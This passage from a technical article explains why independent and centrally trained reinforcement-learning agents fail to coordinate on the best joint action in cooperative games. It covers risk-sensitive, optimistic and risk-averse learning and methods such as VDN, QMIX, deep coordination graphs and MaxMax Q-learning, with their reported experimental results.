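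The long-run outcome can also be too far off to matter. With a mistake rate of 1%, the chance that 40 of 100 hunters make a mistake in the same round is about 1 in 10⁵², so a population that started out hunting would in practice keep hunting.

### Why shared rewards change the answer

Mailath and colleagues add that if both actions have the same worst payoff, the process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The two-action shared-reward game meets this condition because the worst payoff for either action is k.

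Garrido-Merchán draws a more pessimistic conclusion from log-linear learning. In this process, one agent at a time revises its action by applying the Boltzmann rule to the reward each action would give against the partner's current action. In a stag hunt with rewards of 4 for hunting together, 1 for hunting alone and 3 for playing safe, agents at a temperature of 0.5 spend 85% of their time at the safe equilibrium and 12% hunting together. At a temperature of 0.1, they spend 99.995% of their time at the safe equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners that keep exploring select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, even if it isn't the best one.

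That conclusion applies to the stag hunt but not to games with shared rewards. In log-linear learning, the long-run share of time agents spend on a joint action is proportional to exp(Φ/T). Φ is the game's potential, a function that changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff when only that agent switches actions. In a shared-reward game, the reward is such a function, so agents spend the largest share of time on the best joint action.

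In the climbing game at a temperature of 1, the agents would spend 97% of their time at (a, a) and about 2% at (b, b). They could get from (b, b) to (a, a) without incurring the penalty of -30 by going through (b, c) and (a, c), which have payoffs of 6 and 0. Agents that started near (b, b) would take about 3,300 revisions on average to reach (a, a) at a temperature of 1, and about 2.8 million at 0.5.

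Independent learners can't use log-linear learning, because they don't know what reward their other actions would have produced against the partner's current action. They know only each action's average reward over many rounds. With shared rewards, log-linear noise favours the optimum, so the bias towards the safe action comes from this averaging.

### How attitudes to risk change the outcome

The results so far assume that agents care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the average with the entropic risk measure,

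(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the random payoff and E denotes the average. For small β, this is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance. Agents with a positive β are risk-seeking, and agents with a negative β are risk-averse. With β = 0.05, an agent values an even chance of 10 or -10 at 2.4. With β = -0.05, it values the same gamble at -2.4.

In the basic model, agents from one population meet at random, and one agent at a time revises its action. The revising agent either picks the action with the higher risk-adjusted payoff, apart from rare mistakes, or follows a Boltzmann rule. Mohammadi and colleagues compare the payoff-dominant equilibrium with the maximin equilibrium, whose action has the best worst case. If the two differ, there is a single cutoff for β (Theorems 5 and 6). In a large enough population, only the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable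 above the cutoff, and only the maximin equilibrium is below it. The two revision rules can have different cutoffs.

In the stag hunt with rare mistakes, the cutoff is the β at which an agent values an even chance of 10 or k at exactly 2:

| k | Partner must hunt with probability above | Outcome at β = 0 | Cutoff for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Hunt | -0.328 |
| -6 | 50% | Tie | 0 |
| -10 | 60% | Safe | 0.041 |
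| -30 | 80% | Safe | 0.082 |
| -100 | 93% | Safe | 0.087 |

The cutoff never rises above (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, however large the penalty. A risk-seeking agent gives very bad outcomes so little weight that making them worse hardly changes its choice.

Risk attitudes don't affect which equilibrium is selected if one equilibrium pays at least as much as the other, its action has at least as good a worst case, and at least one of the two is strictly better. Mohammadi and colleagues call such an equilibrium super-dominant and prove that large populations select it at any β. They prove the same for two separate populations with different payoffs and risk attitudes (Theorems 8 and 9). The optimum of a two-action shared-reward game is super-dominant, so even very risk-averse agents would reach it in this model.

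With more than two actions, risk attitudes can matter in shared-reward games too. Theorem 11 covers symmetric games in which one equilibrium gives a higher reward than any other action could. If the difference is δ, agents with β above (log 2)/δ select that equilibrium in a large enough population. In Wei and Luke's three-action example, the optimum gives a reward of 10 and the other actions give at most 7, so any β above 0.23 is enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the penalty game, because its two optima tie, or to the climbing game, because it isn't symmetric.

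The theorem has a counterpart for risk-averse agents, but that version can't apply when agents share rewards. It requires an action whose worst payoff is higher than anything another action could earn against it. In a symmetric shared-reward game, when one agent plays b and the other plays c, both agents receive the same payoff, so neither action can satisfy the condition.

Unlike independent learners, these agents know the payoffs and the share of the population playing each action. The population size that the theorems require can also grow without limit as β approaches the cutoff.

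### Optimism as a preference for risk

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the same risk measure to give optimistic learning methods a common theory. An agent assigns the team's current policy the value of a better policy the team could switch to, minus a penalty for how far that policy is from the current one. When the penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, this optimistic value equals the entropic risk measure with a positive β.

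The resulting algorithm needs only an agent's own actions and rewards, plus the state if the game has several. In a repeated game, its update becomes

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(exp(βr)/β − Q(a)).

The agent still averages, but it averages exp(βr) instead of the reward r. With β = 0.15, exp(βr) is 5.2 for a reward of 11, 1 for a reward of 0 and 0.01 for a reward of -30, so a penalty of -30 counts as only slightly worse than a reward of 0. In the climbing game, both agents rank action a first against a random partner once β is above about 0.125.

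Like other optimistic methods, this one can't distinguish high rewards due to luck from those due to a cooperative partner. In the version of the climbing game where (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, agent 1 ranks b above a against a random partner at every positive β. Raising β gives more weight to the 14 as well as the 11. The algorithm's derivation also assumes deterministic state transitions.

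Optimism doesn't remove the poor equilibria either. An appendix proves that a policy without randomness is a stationary point of the optimistic objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. If a partner always plays b, the agent has no uncertainty about the partner's action to be optimistic about. At (b, b) in the climbing game with ε = 0.05, β would have to exceed about 1 for the agents to prefer a, which is eight times the value they need at the start. Risk-seeking agents are therefore much better at avoiding the poor equilibrium than at leaving it.

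Two experiments tested the approach. In a small grid world, two agents earned the most by moving to position 2 together, but incurred a penalty of -10 if one strayed to a neighbouring position. Position 4 was a safer equilibrium with a lower reward. Ordinary learning led mostly to position 4 and optimistic learning to position 2. The researchers calculated the values exactly in this test, so it shows which behaviour the objective favours, but not whether agents could learn that behaviour from experience.

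In the second experiment, two agents jointly controlled a table and had to keep a ball at its centre. They learned from samples, with ten runs per method:

| Method | Mean final return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Decentralised Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

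The best optimistic setting leads ordinary Q-learning by only 2.1 points and hysteretic learning by 1.3, and each lead is only about one and a half standard errors. Ordinary learners already come within about 1% of the best method on this task, so it can't show much about severe miscoordination.

### Caution with unfamiliar partners

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, recommend the opposite attitude, risk aversion. Their agents judge a strategy by how well it would do if the partner became less helpful, with a penalty that keeps this imagined partner close to the real one. When the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this criterion is the entropic risk measure with a negative β.

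In their theory's games, each agent receives the shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort. These aren't pure shared-reward games, because an agent can gain by leaving the work to its partner. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, and the object stops two thirds of the way there. More cautious robots push harder, because each allows for the possibility that the other will do less. As caution increases, each robot's payoff rises until each supplies 40% of the force, then falls because the penalty for extra effort outweighs the benefit.

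Qu and colleagues prove that the expected shared reward rises with risk aversion in a class of games like this one, as long as the risk-averse equilibrium is well defined. They also prove that in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which the players' effort costs differ by more than a given amount.

Their algorithm, SRPO, trains each agent with an adversary that takes the partner's role and tries to lower the agent's payoff without straying too far from the partner's actual policy. The researchers compared SRPO with IPPO, a standard policy-gradient method that trains each agent independently, and then paired agents that had not trained together.

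In a simplified kitchen game, IPPO always produced one agent that worked and one that avoided moving. When two idle agents from different teams were paired, they did badly. SRPO agents shared the work and earned more than IPPO agents, even with their training partners. In Tag, where two agents chase a third, SRPO did slightly worse than IPPO in training but kept almost all of its performance with a new teammate, while IPPO's performance fell sharply. SRPO's performance also dropped less with new partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

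A small test with language models gave similar results. Two models debated school mathematics problems for three rounds, and a problem counted as solved only if both got it right. Across six pairings of separately trained models, SRPO raised joint accuracy by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points, with the largest gain from 71.1% to 84.8%.

### Training partners and new partners

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking* reports how well agents do with the partners they trained with, while the main benefit that Qu and colleagues report is with new partners, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

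Caution also has different effects in the two games. In the robot example, a cautious robot works harder because it can make up for the other's lack of effort, whereas a cautious player in a stag hunt stops hunting because it can't make up for a missing partner. Mohammadi and colleagues' results imply that at k = 0, where risk-neutral agents would hunt, strong enough risk aversion would leave everyone with 2 instead of 10. The benefit in the robot example is therefore no reason to expect caution to help when mismatched actions are costly.

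In the penalty game, whether an optimistic method earns more than settling on the safe action b can depend on whether agents play with their training partners or new ones. Suppose many pairs train separately with an optimistic method, and half settle on (a, a) and half on (c, c). Every agent earns 10 with its training partner. After a random reshuffle, partners match only about half the time, so the agents average -45 at k = -100. Agents from pairs that settled on (b, b) would still earn 2 with one another, so the optimistic method does worse with new partners when k is below -6. The threshold is the same as in the stag hunt because the comparison is again between an even chance of 10 or k and a certain 2. A shared convention for choosing between a and c would remove this disadvantage without making the agents more cautious.

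The climbing game has only one optimum, so agents from separately trained pairs that reach it would earn 11 with each other as well as with their original partners. An agent that had settled on b would receive -30 with one of them. Agents that settle at (b, b) therefore earn 4 points less per round with their training partners than they would at the optimum, and settling doesn't protect them against a new partner.

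Neither paper tested this directly. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking* has no experiment with separately trained partners, and Qu and colleagues' comparison did not include the climbing game or the penalty game.

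## Does the failure persist in larger tasks and with neural networks?

The failure persists in tasks with many states, even when the agents use neural networks. A penalty for miscoordination can make a good action taken several steps earlier look bad, so agents may stop reaching the situation in which they need to practise coordinating. Training the agents together, with access to everyone's actions, doesn't reliably prevent the failure either.

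### How a later penalty hides an earlier action

In Boutilier's game, agent 1 chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a risky one that requires matching actions. Matignon and colleagues found that, in the version with fixed rewards, lowering the reward for a mismatch, k, from 0 to -100 cut independent Q-learners' success rate from 100% to 6%.

The full Q-learning update shows how the penalty affects agent 1's first choice:

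Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, u) − Q(s, a)).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the maximum runs over the agent's actions u in the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action's value thus includes the best value the agent expects in the next state, so when that value is low, the action's value is lower too.

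Suppose that matching brings 10 and a mismatch brings k = -100, and ignore discounting. While both agents choose at random between their two matching actions, each action earns -45 on average. Agent 1 therefore values the risky route at -45 and the safe one at 7. The two matching actions look equally bad, so neither makes the other look worse by comparison. The safe route has the same role as action c in the climbing game, except that agent 1 must choose it one step earlier.

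Once agent 1 prefers the safe route, the agents get little practice at matching. In this experiment each agent explored at a fixed rate of 5%, so agent 1 would take the risky route only about once in 40 episodes.

Agents that have learned to match can also stop matching. At that exploration rate, a partner plays its preferred action 97.5% of the time, so the risky route averages 7.25, barely more than the safe one. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, a single penalty lowers the value of the matching action from 10 to -1. Even if the agents match in every later episode, that low value reduces agent 1's estimate of the risky route at its first choice, and after four more episodes agent 1 prefers the safe route. With no penalty (k = 0), the same mismatch lowers the value of the matching action only to 9.

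### Two predators and one prey

Matignon and colleagues also tested a pursuit task on a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges join. Two predators capture a randomly moving prey if both stand next to it and one moves onto it while the other stays put. Each capture brings a reward of 10, but both predators receive -50 if one moves onto the prey without support or if they end up in the same cell. The predators see where they are relative to the prey, but not each other's actions.

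After 10,000 training trials of 1,000 steps each, the results were as follows. The penalties are averages over the last 1,000 test trials, in which the predators did not explore:

| Method | Captures per trial | Penalties per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fewest | 2.3 |
| Distributed Q-learning | About 25 | 6.1 |
| WoLF-PHC | About 40 | 3.7 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | About 40 | 3.3 |

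One penalty cancels the reward from five captures. Hysteretic learners made about twelve captures per penalty, but distributed learners made only about four, so the distributed learners lost reward overall even though they caught the prey regularly. Distributed learners never lower a value after a penalty, which makes it hard for them to learn to avoid collisions and unsupported attacks.

Ordinary Q-learners had the fewest captures and also the fewest penalties, probably because they attacked less often. A predator that keeps its distance can't catch the prey, but it also can't attack without support. If a successful attack yields 10 and a failed one yields -50, attacking is better than doing nothing only when it succeeds more than 83% of the time. An agent that learns from average rewards while its partner is still unreliable therefore has good reason to stay away.

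Matignon and colleagues didn't test this explanation in the pursuit task, but they saw similar behaviour in a task where 270 actuators had to push an object across a surface to a goal. The reward for reaching the goal was 10, and the penalty was -50 whenever the object touched the east or west edge. Ordinary Q-learners learned to move the object in circles, away from the edges. After 300 trials they needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, compared with three steps on the best route without noise, and the object still touched an edge about four times per trial.

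At most 16 actuators could act on the object at once, so the others didn't add noise to the reward. This made the large number of agents less of an obstacle.

### A climbing game for neural networks

A table of Q-values becomes impractical when agents can encounter millions of situations. A neural network can instead estimate the values from what an agent observes, so experience in one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones. Such agents usually train on samples from a replay memory, which stores their past experiences. This creates a further difficulty for independent learners, because some of those experiences date from when their partners behaved differently.

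Palmer and colleagues built a version of the climbing game for such agents in 2018. Two firefighters move around a grid, pick up one piece of equipment each and go to a fire. They can't change their equipment during an episode, and they receive a reward only at the end. Action a is an explosive device, b is a fire extinguisher and c is a fire blanket:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
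| a | 0.8 | -1 | 0 |
| b | -1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, agent 1 averages -0.07 for a, 0.03 for b and 0.13 for c, the same order as in the original game, but the penalty is smaller relative to the best reward. If the partner splits its other choices evenly between b and c, agent 1 ranks a first once the partner chooses a at least 47% of the time, compared with 61% in the original game.

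Spreading the game over time also let trained agents with mismatched equipment avoid the penalty by staying away from the fire, so Palmer and colleagues ended each episode after 10,000 steps with a reward of -1. Agents can still benefit from delaying under the discount factor of 0.95, because a penalty of -1 that is 50 steps away counts as only about -0.08.

The agents could see each other choose equipment in one layout but chose in separate rooms in the other. Palmer and colleagues ran each method 30 times per setting. With fixed rewards, lenient learners and hysteretic learners with β/α = 0.5 mostly learned to choose explosives. Hysteretic learners with β/α = 0.9, which are close to ordinary Q-learners, shifted towards choosing the fire blanket.

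Random rewards made coordination harder. Two extinguishers now gave a reward of 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise, so an agent that gave little weight to the zeros rated them above two explosives. Lenient learners coped when only this reward was random. They struggled in the separate rooms when all rewards were random, and had limited success there when moving civilians also blocked their paths.

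The problem arose partly because leniency fades separately for each combination of observation and action. A larger task has more combinations, so each one comes up less often and the agents stay lenient for longer. They hadn't settled after 10,000 episodes. Faster fading left them vulnerable to long periods of miscoordination, in which they learned from the penalties. In a simpler layout, they chose explosives sooner when fewer cells gave access to the fire.

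Palmer and colleagues' method, negative update intervals, is meant to separate penalties from bad luck. For each piece of equipment, an agent estimates the range of total rewards that coordinated play can bring, and it leaves episodes that fall below that range out of its replay memory. An agent carrying an explosive can then ignore the -1 it gets when its partner carries an extinguisher. An agent carrying an extinguisher can keep both the 1s and the 0s that two extinguishers bring, learn that they average 0.6, and still prefer the explosive, which is worth 0.8.

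This method mostly found the best choice in both layouts, although a couple of runs faltered in the separate rooms when all rewards were random. It never uses the partner's action, but a designer has to specify which parts of each agent's own behaviour count as choosing equipment. Penalties also need to be lower than the rewards from coordinated play. In the fully random version, an explosive and an extinguisher give a reward of either -1 or 0.2. An agent with an extinguisher can exclude the -1 but not the 0.2, which falls between the 0 and 1 that two extinguishers give.

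Seeing the partner's choice helped many of the other learners. One agent could wait to see what the other picked up and then respond, instead of guessing as it would have to if both chose at once. Hysteretic learners with β/α at 0.7 or 0.9 coordinated on explosives in many runs when they could watch each other, but in only two runs when they couldn't.

The advantage didn't hold for lenient learners with fixed rewards, which found the best choice in more runs when they chose separately. The comparison also leaves out episodes in which one agent had an explosive and the other an extinguisher, so it shows which equipment the agents coordinated on but not how often they coordinated.

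### Why central training can still rank the best action last

Methods that train the agents together can use every agent's action, so they can distinguish the reward for (a, a) from the penalty for (a, b). Whether they do depends on how they represent the value of a joint action.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the joint value as a sum of one value per agent. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest value, and together these choices maximise the sum. However, a sum can't represent that action a is good only when the partner also plays a.

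In the climbing game, if all nine joint actions occur equally often in training, the best-fitting sum gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average of -3.44. The estimate for (a, a) is then -9.2 instead of 11, and the estimate for (c, c) is 8.8 instead of 5. Each agent therefore ranks its actions by their average reward against a random partner, as an independent learner would.

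Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested neural networks with six agents and three actions each. In their climbing game, the team receives 6 if everyone plays *a*, 0 if only some do, and 3 if nobody does. With random partners, playing *a* earns about 0.02 on average, while each other action earns about 0.40. The networks trained on 100,000 randomly chosen joint actions, so any failure couldn't be due to exploration fading too early.

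Both VDN and independent learners chose a joint action worth 3 instead of the best one, worth 6, even though they ranked 726 of the 729 joint actions correctly. A network with a separate output for every joint action also usually failed, because 100,000 examples weren't enough for it to learn all 729 values accurately. Of the ten or so alternatives, only the one that summed values for all 15 pairs of agents found the optimum.

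The pairwise method didn't always work. In a six-agent penalty game with two optima worth 6, a safe equilibrium worth 3 and a penalty of -6, it chose a joint action worth 0, while VDN and independent learners found the safe equilibrium.

QMIX, a popular successor to VDN, combines the agents' values more flexibly, requiring only that raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues explain in *Weighted QMIX* that this requirement still prevents QMIX from representing games in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what the other agents do. The climbing game is one of these games.

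*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) points out that methods with this restriction can represent an optimal policy but may fail to learn it. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this failure in a small game where the reward is 8 if both agents play *a*, -12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. QMIX valued all five joint actions that include *a* at -7.76, close to their average of -8, and the other four at about 0, so it avoided *a*.

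With a different way of exploring, the same kind of network valued (a, a) at 7.8 and every other joint action at about -6.3. Neither set of values is accurate, but only the second leads to the best joint action. The second set is also slightly closer to the true rewards, with squared errors over the nine cells adding up to about 296, compared with 320 for the first. In this game, QMIX's restriction made some error unavoidable but didn't force the network to misrank the best joint action.

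### Eight hunters and a small penalty

Böhmer and colleagues tested these methods on a larger task where eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. If two agents next to the same prey both try to catch it, the team receives 10, and the prey and both agents leave the grid. An agent that tries alone incurs a penalty p. Since every catch removes two agents, the team can make at most four catches and earn at most 40.

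With no penalty (p = 0), VDN did as well as the best method. It became less reliable as the penalty grew and failed completely at -1.5. At -2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0, which is what agents get if they never try to catch anything.

Even with a penalty of only -2 and a reward of 10, an attempt has a positive expected return only if it succeeds more than one time in six, assuming waiting is worth nothing. A partner that is already next to the prey and picks randomly among its five available actions joins in one time in five. Early in training there is often no partner next to the prey, so most attempts fail. Unlike the two-action games in which both actions risk the same penalty, this task gives each agent a completely safe alternative.

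### What the remedies let agents see

The methods that succeed in tasks like these give the agents different amounts of information:

| Method | Uses others' actions in training | Agents exchange messages while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Negative update intervals | No | No |
| MaxMax Q-learning | No | No |
| VDN and QMIX | Yes | No |
| Optimistic ε-greedy exploration | Yes | No |
| Deep coordination graphs | Yes | Yes |

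Only the first two address the original problem, in which actions stay hidden during learning.

Deep coordination graphs, Böhmer and colleagues' own method, add values for the joint actions of pairs of agents, so a pair can learn that catching together is good and catching alone is bad. Before each move, linked agents exchange messages to find the joint action with the highest estimated total value. When every pair was linked, all runs solved the hunting task at a penalty of -2.

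When the links between agents formed only a line, a ring or a star, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the first successful catches may have involved unlinked agents, and that the agents then learned to stop trying before any linked pair had caught prey.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, language models write the agents' policies, and each policy can depend on the other agent's policy. This gives an agent more information than seeing its partner's past actions would, so success in the climbing and penalty games wouldn't show that independent learners can avoid this miscoordination.

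### Learning from what a partner could have done

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents MaxMax Q-learning, a method for agents that cannot see each other's actions. Each agent stores only the state, its own action, the reward and the next state. When it updates its value, it considers the next state that actually followed, as an ordinary Q-learner does, and also other states that could have followed if its partners had acted differently.

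To do this, it trains two networks to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of each number that describes the next state. It samples possible next states between these limits (15 in the main experiments) and adds the one that actually occurred. It then updates its value using whichever state gives the highest reward plus future value. If a partner has sometimes moved towards the target, the agent can value its own approach as if the partner would come too.

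The main tests used two disc-shaped agents that both had to enter a zone around a target. An agent that entered alone caused a penalty of 0.2 or 0.5 per step. The baselines were an independent Q-learning method for continuous actions and its hysteretic version. These are mean returns over eight runs, where values closer to zero are better:

| Task | MaxMax | Independent | Hysteretic |
|---|---|---|---|
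| Two agents, penalty 0.2 | -15.7 | -30.9 | -19.1 |
| Two agents, penalty 0.5 | -18.0 | -60.3 | -50.1 |
| Three agents, penalty 0.2 | -34.8 | -60.1 | -45.5 |
| Two predators, moving prey | -35.3 | -56.6 | -49.4 |
| Simulated two-agent robot | -134.1 | -163.8 | -152.7 |

The first two rows show the effect of the penalty most clearly. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 hardly changed the result for MaxMax learners but roughly halved the performance of ordinary ones. Agents lose 1.2 per step outside the zone, so a return of about -60 matches 50 steps outside. The 95% confidence interval at the larger penalty was only ±0.07, which suggests that the agents ended up avoiding the zone in every run.

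The reward rule makes the edge of the zone especially unattractive. Two agents that enter together get about -1.2 per step just inside the edge, which is no better than staying outside. They gain only by moving closer to the target, whereas an agent that enters alone gets the full penalty immediately.

MaxMax Q-learning didn't clearly beat the other methods in every task. In a longer task where the agents could earn a bonus by visiting a second target first, its return of -215 was close to the hysteretic learners' -234, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. On the simulated robot, a version of ideal independent Q-learning, another decentralised method, reached -135.7, almost the same as MaxMax.

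The method also depends on seeing the effects of a partner's actions. It predicts the reward from the current state and the next one, which works when the next state includes the partner's new position. The repeated climbing game has only one state, so the next state is the same after (a, a) as after (a, b). The method as described would predict the same reward for both, although the actual rewards are 11 and -30, so its success in navigation doesn't carry over to the games in which researchers first studied the problem.

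Random events are a second difficulty, because a MaxMax learner may credit its partner with a good outcome that was due to luck. The method's derivation assumes that joint actions have predictable results, but the method still did better than the baselines in one additional test with random transitions and rewards. The prediction ranges also treat each part of the state separately, so they can combine positions and speeds that never occur together.

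*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* adds optimism to policy-gradient methods too, by replacing negative advantages with zero. An action's advantage measures how much better it did than expected, so with this change, an action that did worse than expected doesn't directly become less likely. This resembles distributed Q-learning, which ignores rewards below an action's current value.

### Trying the best joint action more often

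Zhang and colleagues attribute VDN's and QMIX's errors partly to how the agents explore. The networks fit common joint actions more closely than rare ones because common ones contribute more to the training error. If the agents seldom try the best joint action, even a large error in its estimated value adds little to the training error and can persist.

The proposed remedy gives each agent a second, optimistic network that estimates the highest return an action could bring. The agents still act on their ordinary values most of the time, but when they explore, they favour actions with high optimistic values instead of choosing uniformly. With three actions and the settings for the hunting task, the action with the highest optimistic value could account for up to 79% of an agent's exploratory choices, compared with 33% under ordinary ε-greedy exploration. At that maximum, two agents exploring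 at the same time would try their best joint action 62% of the time instead of 11%.

The optimistic networks train on the whole team's reward, the global state and every agent's action, so this isn't a method for independent learners. In the matrix games and the hunting task, Zhang and colleagues gave worse-than-expected outcomes a weight of 0.01 instead of ignoring them entirely, much as a hysteretic learner uses a smaller learning rate for such outcomes.

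A test of optimistic exploration used a hunting task with the same reward of 10 for a joint catch and five runs per setting. Both VDN and QMIX learned to hunt with this method at penalties of -2 and -4. Ordinary QMIX ended with a return of 0 at both penalties, while ordinary VDN succeeded at -2 but failed at -4.

VDN's success at -2 conflicts with its failure at -1.5 in Böhmer and colleagues' study. The reward rule is the same, but different training settings could have shifted the point at which VDN fails. The exact threshold therefore matters less than the finding in both studies that a large enough penalty leads agents to stop hunting.

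At a penalty of -4, Zhang and colleagues also tried QMIX with two common exploration methods, noisy value estimates and extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar situations. Both ended with a return of 0, as did ordinary ε-greedy exploration. Exploration had to make joint catches more likely, not just vary the agents' behaviour.

Agents trained with Weighted QMIX or QTRAN, two other methods with central training, also learned to hunt, but more slowly. Weighted QMIX counts good joint actions more heavily in the training error. QTRAN learns a separate value for the joint action and uses it to correct the agents' own values.

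*QSIM* corrects for a different error, overestimation, by weighting actions according to their similarity. Q-learning repeatedly takes the highest of many estimates, which is often one that happens to be too high. If nine joint actions were all worth 0 and each estimate had a standard error of 1, the highest estimate would average about 1.5. With 729 joint actions, it would average just over 3. Relative overgeneralization makes the estimated value of the best action too low, so reducing overestimation doesn't by itself make that action look better.

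### When penalties are not the main problem

Agents can do poorly in a large cooperative task even without mismatch penalties, so poor results alone don't show that penalties are to blame. Matignon and colleagues tested a second pursuit task, which had no such penalties. Four predators had to surround a prey but saw one another's positions only roughly. Ordinary Q-learners needed more than 5,000 trials before their first captures, then improved quickly. Distributed learners failed because the imprecise observations made outcomes look random. WoLF-PHC made about 100 captures per trial in three runs and none in the other two.

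Hysteretic learners improved more slowly than ordinary ones here, although they had done much better in the two-predator task. This may be because more of the bad outcomes came from noise and fewer from a partner's mistakes.

Missing information can also limit a team. In another hunting task from Böhmer and colleagues, one agent could catch prey alone, but a coin toss at each step decided whether a catch earned 1 or -1. A signal in one corner of the grid showed the current result. Agents acting separately could at best herd prey towards that corner, where they could see the signal. Deep coordination graphs did much better because one agent could watch the signal and share what it saw with linked agents. Acting alone was not punished in this task, so their advantage came from sharing observations.

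The same distinction matters for StarCraft, a computer game whose combat scenarios are often used to test cooperative agents. Böhmer and colleagues found that VDN and deep coordination graphs performed similarly on almost all of the six maps they tried, and concluded that these scenarios probably don't involve relative overgeneralization. But Zhang and colleagues found that optimistic exploration improved VDN and QMIX on nearly all of their six maps, which they attribute to better estimates of undervalued actions.

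An action can be undervalued for reasons other than a partner's mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a powerful unit should retreat between attacks, but it undervalues retreating because the game rewards damage immediately, gives nothing for moving, and the benefit of retreating comes later. Optimistic exploration can help with this problem too, so the StarCraft results support it as a general way of exploring but are weak evidence that it solves miscoordination. The hunting task is the better test because its penalty is explicit and the experimenters can change it without changing the rest of the task.
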